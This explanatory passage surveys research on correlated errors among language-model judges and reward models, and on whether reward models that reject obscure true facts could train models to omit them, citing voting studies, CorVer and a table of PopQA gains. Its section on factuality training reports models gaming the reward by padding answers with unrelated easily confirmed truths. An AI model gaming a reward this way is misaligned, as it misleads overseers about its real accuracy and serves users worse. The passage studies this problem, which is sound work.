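Studies disagree about whether models from different developers are much safer to combine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, and found that pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

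A majority vote among models can still reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote overruled at least one correct model on about 14% of all questions.

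None of these studies measured how often several models reject the same true claim about an obscure entity. The correlation may well be higher for such claims, because a fact that is rare in one training corpus is usually rare in others, but this is an inference.

One way to find a model's errors doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Similarly, a judge that rejects both "the fair exists" and "the fair does not exist" has made a mistake. This method can't detect the error if a judge consistently denies that a real fair exists, and the researchers found many shared errors that were consistent in this way.

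### What a mistaken judge could teach another model

After pretraining, developers often score a language model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a second model, called a reward model. If the reward model treats rarely mentioned facts as false, this training could teach the language model to leave them out.

Suppose a statement earns one point if the reward model accepts it, loses one if the reward model rejects it, and scores nothing if the writer omits it. The writer is right about 90% of the rare facts it might mention, and the reward model rejects 90% of false statements. If it also rejects 10% of true ones, the expected score for mentioning a rare fact is

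0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.64

If it rejects 70% of true ones, the first bracket becomes 0.3 − 0.7 and the expected score falls to −0.44. The writer then scores higher by leaving out rare facts, even though it is nearly always right about them.

Badhe and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that reward models learn mostly from examples about common subjects, and that training with these models can lead to a generic style that lacks specific but rare details. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) also hypothesize that a reward model and the model it trains may have the same gaps, so that one model's uncertain knowledge confirms the other's. They did not test this hypothesis.

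The researchers' own method, CorVer, comes close to an experiment on penalising rare truths. It judges facts with a program instead of a reward model. For each sentence the model writes, the program picks out the subject and object and counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 points for a count of zero and 0.1 for a count of one to four, and gains 0.1 for a count of 20 or more. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with counts of at least 20 were correct, as were 24% of those with a count of zero. The method therefore penalises many true sentences because their subjects are obscure.

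Even so, the six models trained this way got better at answering questions about obscure entities. The table shows their average accuracy gain on PopQA.

| Popularity of the entity in the question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 7.0 |
| Second quarter | 5.2 |
| Third quarter | 7.6 |
| Most popular quarter | 12.3 |

Training widened the performance gap between famous and obscure entities but did not make the models worse on either, which is evidence against the simplest form of the worry. However, CorVer also rewards correct final answers, no matter how rare the fact, and penalises a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so the models had little to gain from avoiding obscure subjects. PopQA also tests each fact with a direct question, so it can't show whether a model has stopped mentioning rare facts when it is free to choose what to write.

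Other work on factuality training has shown that models learn which statements are safe to make. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method that rewards supported claims and found that the reward rose as a model added true statements unrelated to the question. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such padding. If a model can score well with easily confirmed facts, training gives it less incentive to risk obscure ones, though the study did not sort claims by popularity.

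A checklist of known facts can cause the same problem as an incomplete database. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models with a list of verified facts that the original model already knew. In one variant, a reward model scored only the claims that seemed missing from the list. This variant did slightly worse on most measures, possibly because it treated some valid claims as new and scored them unreliably.
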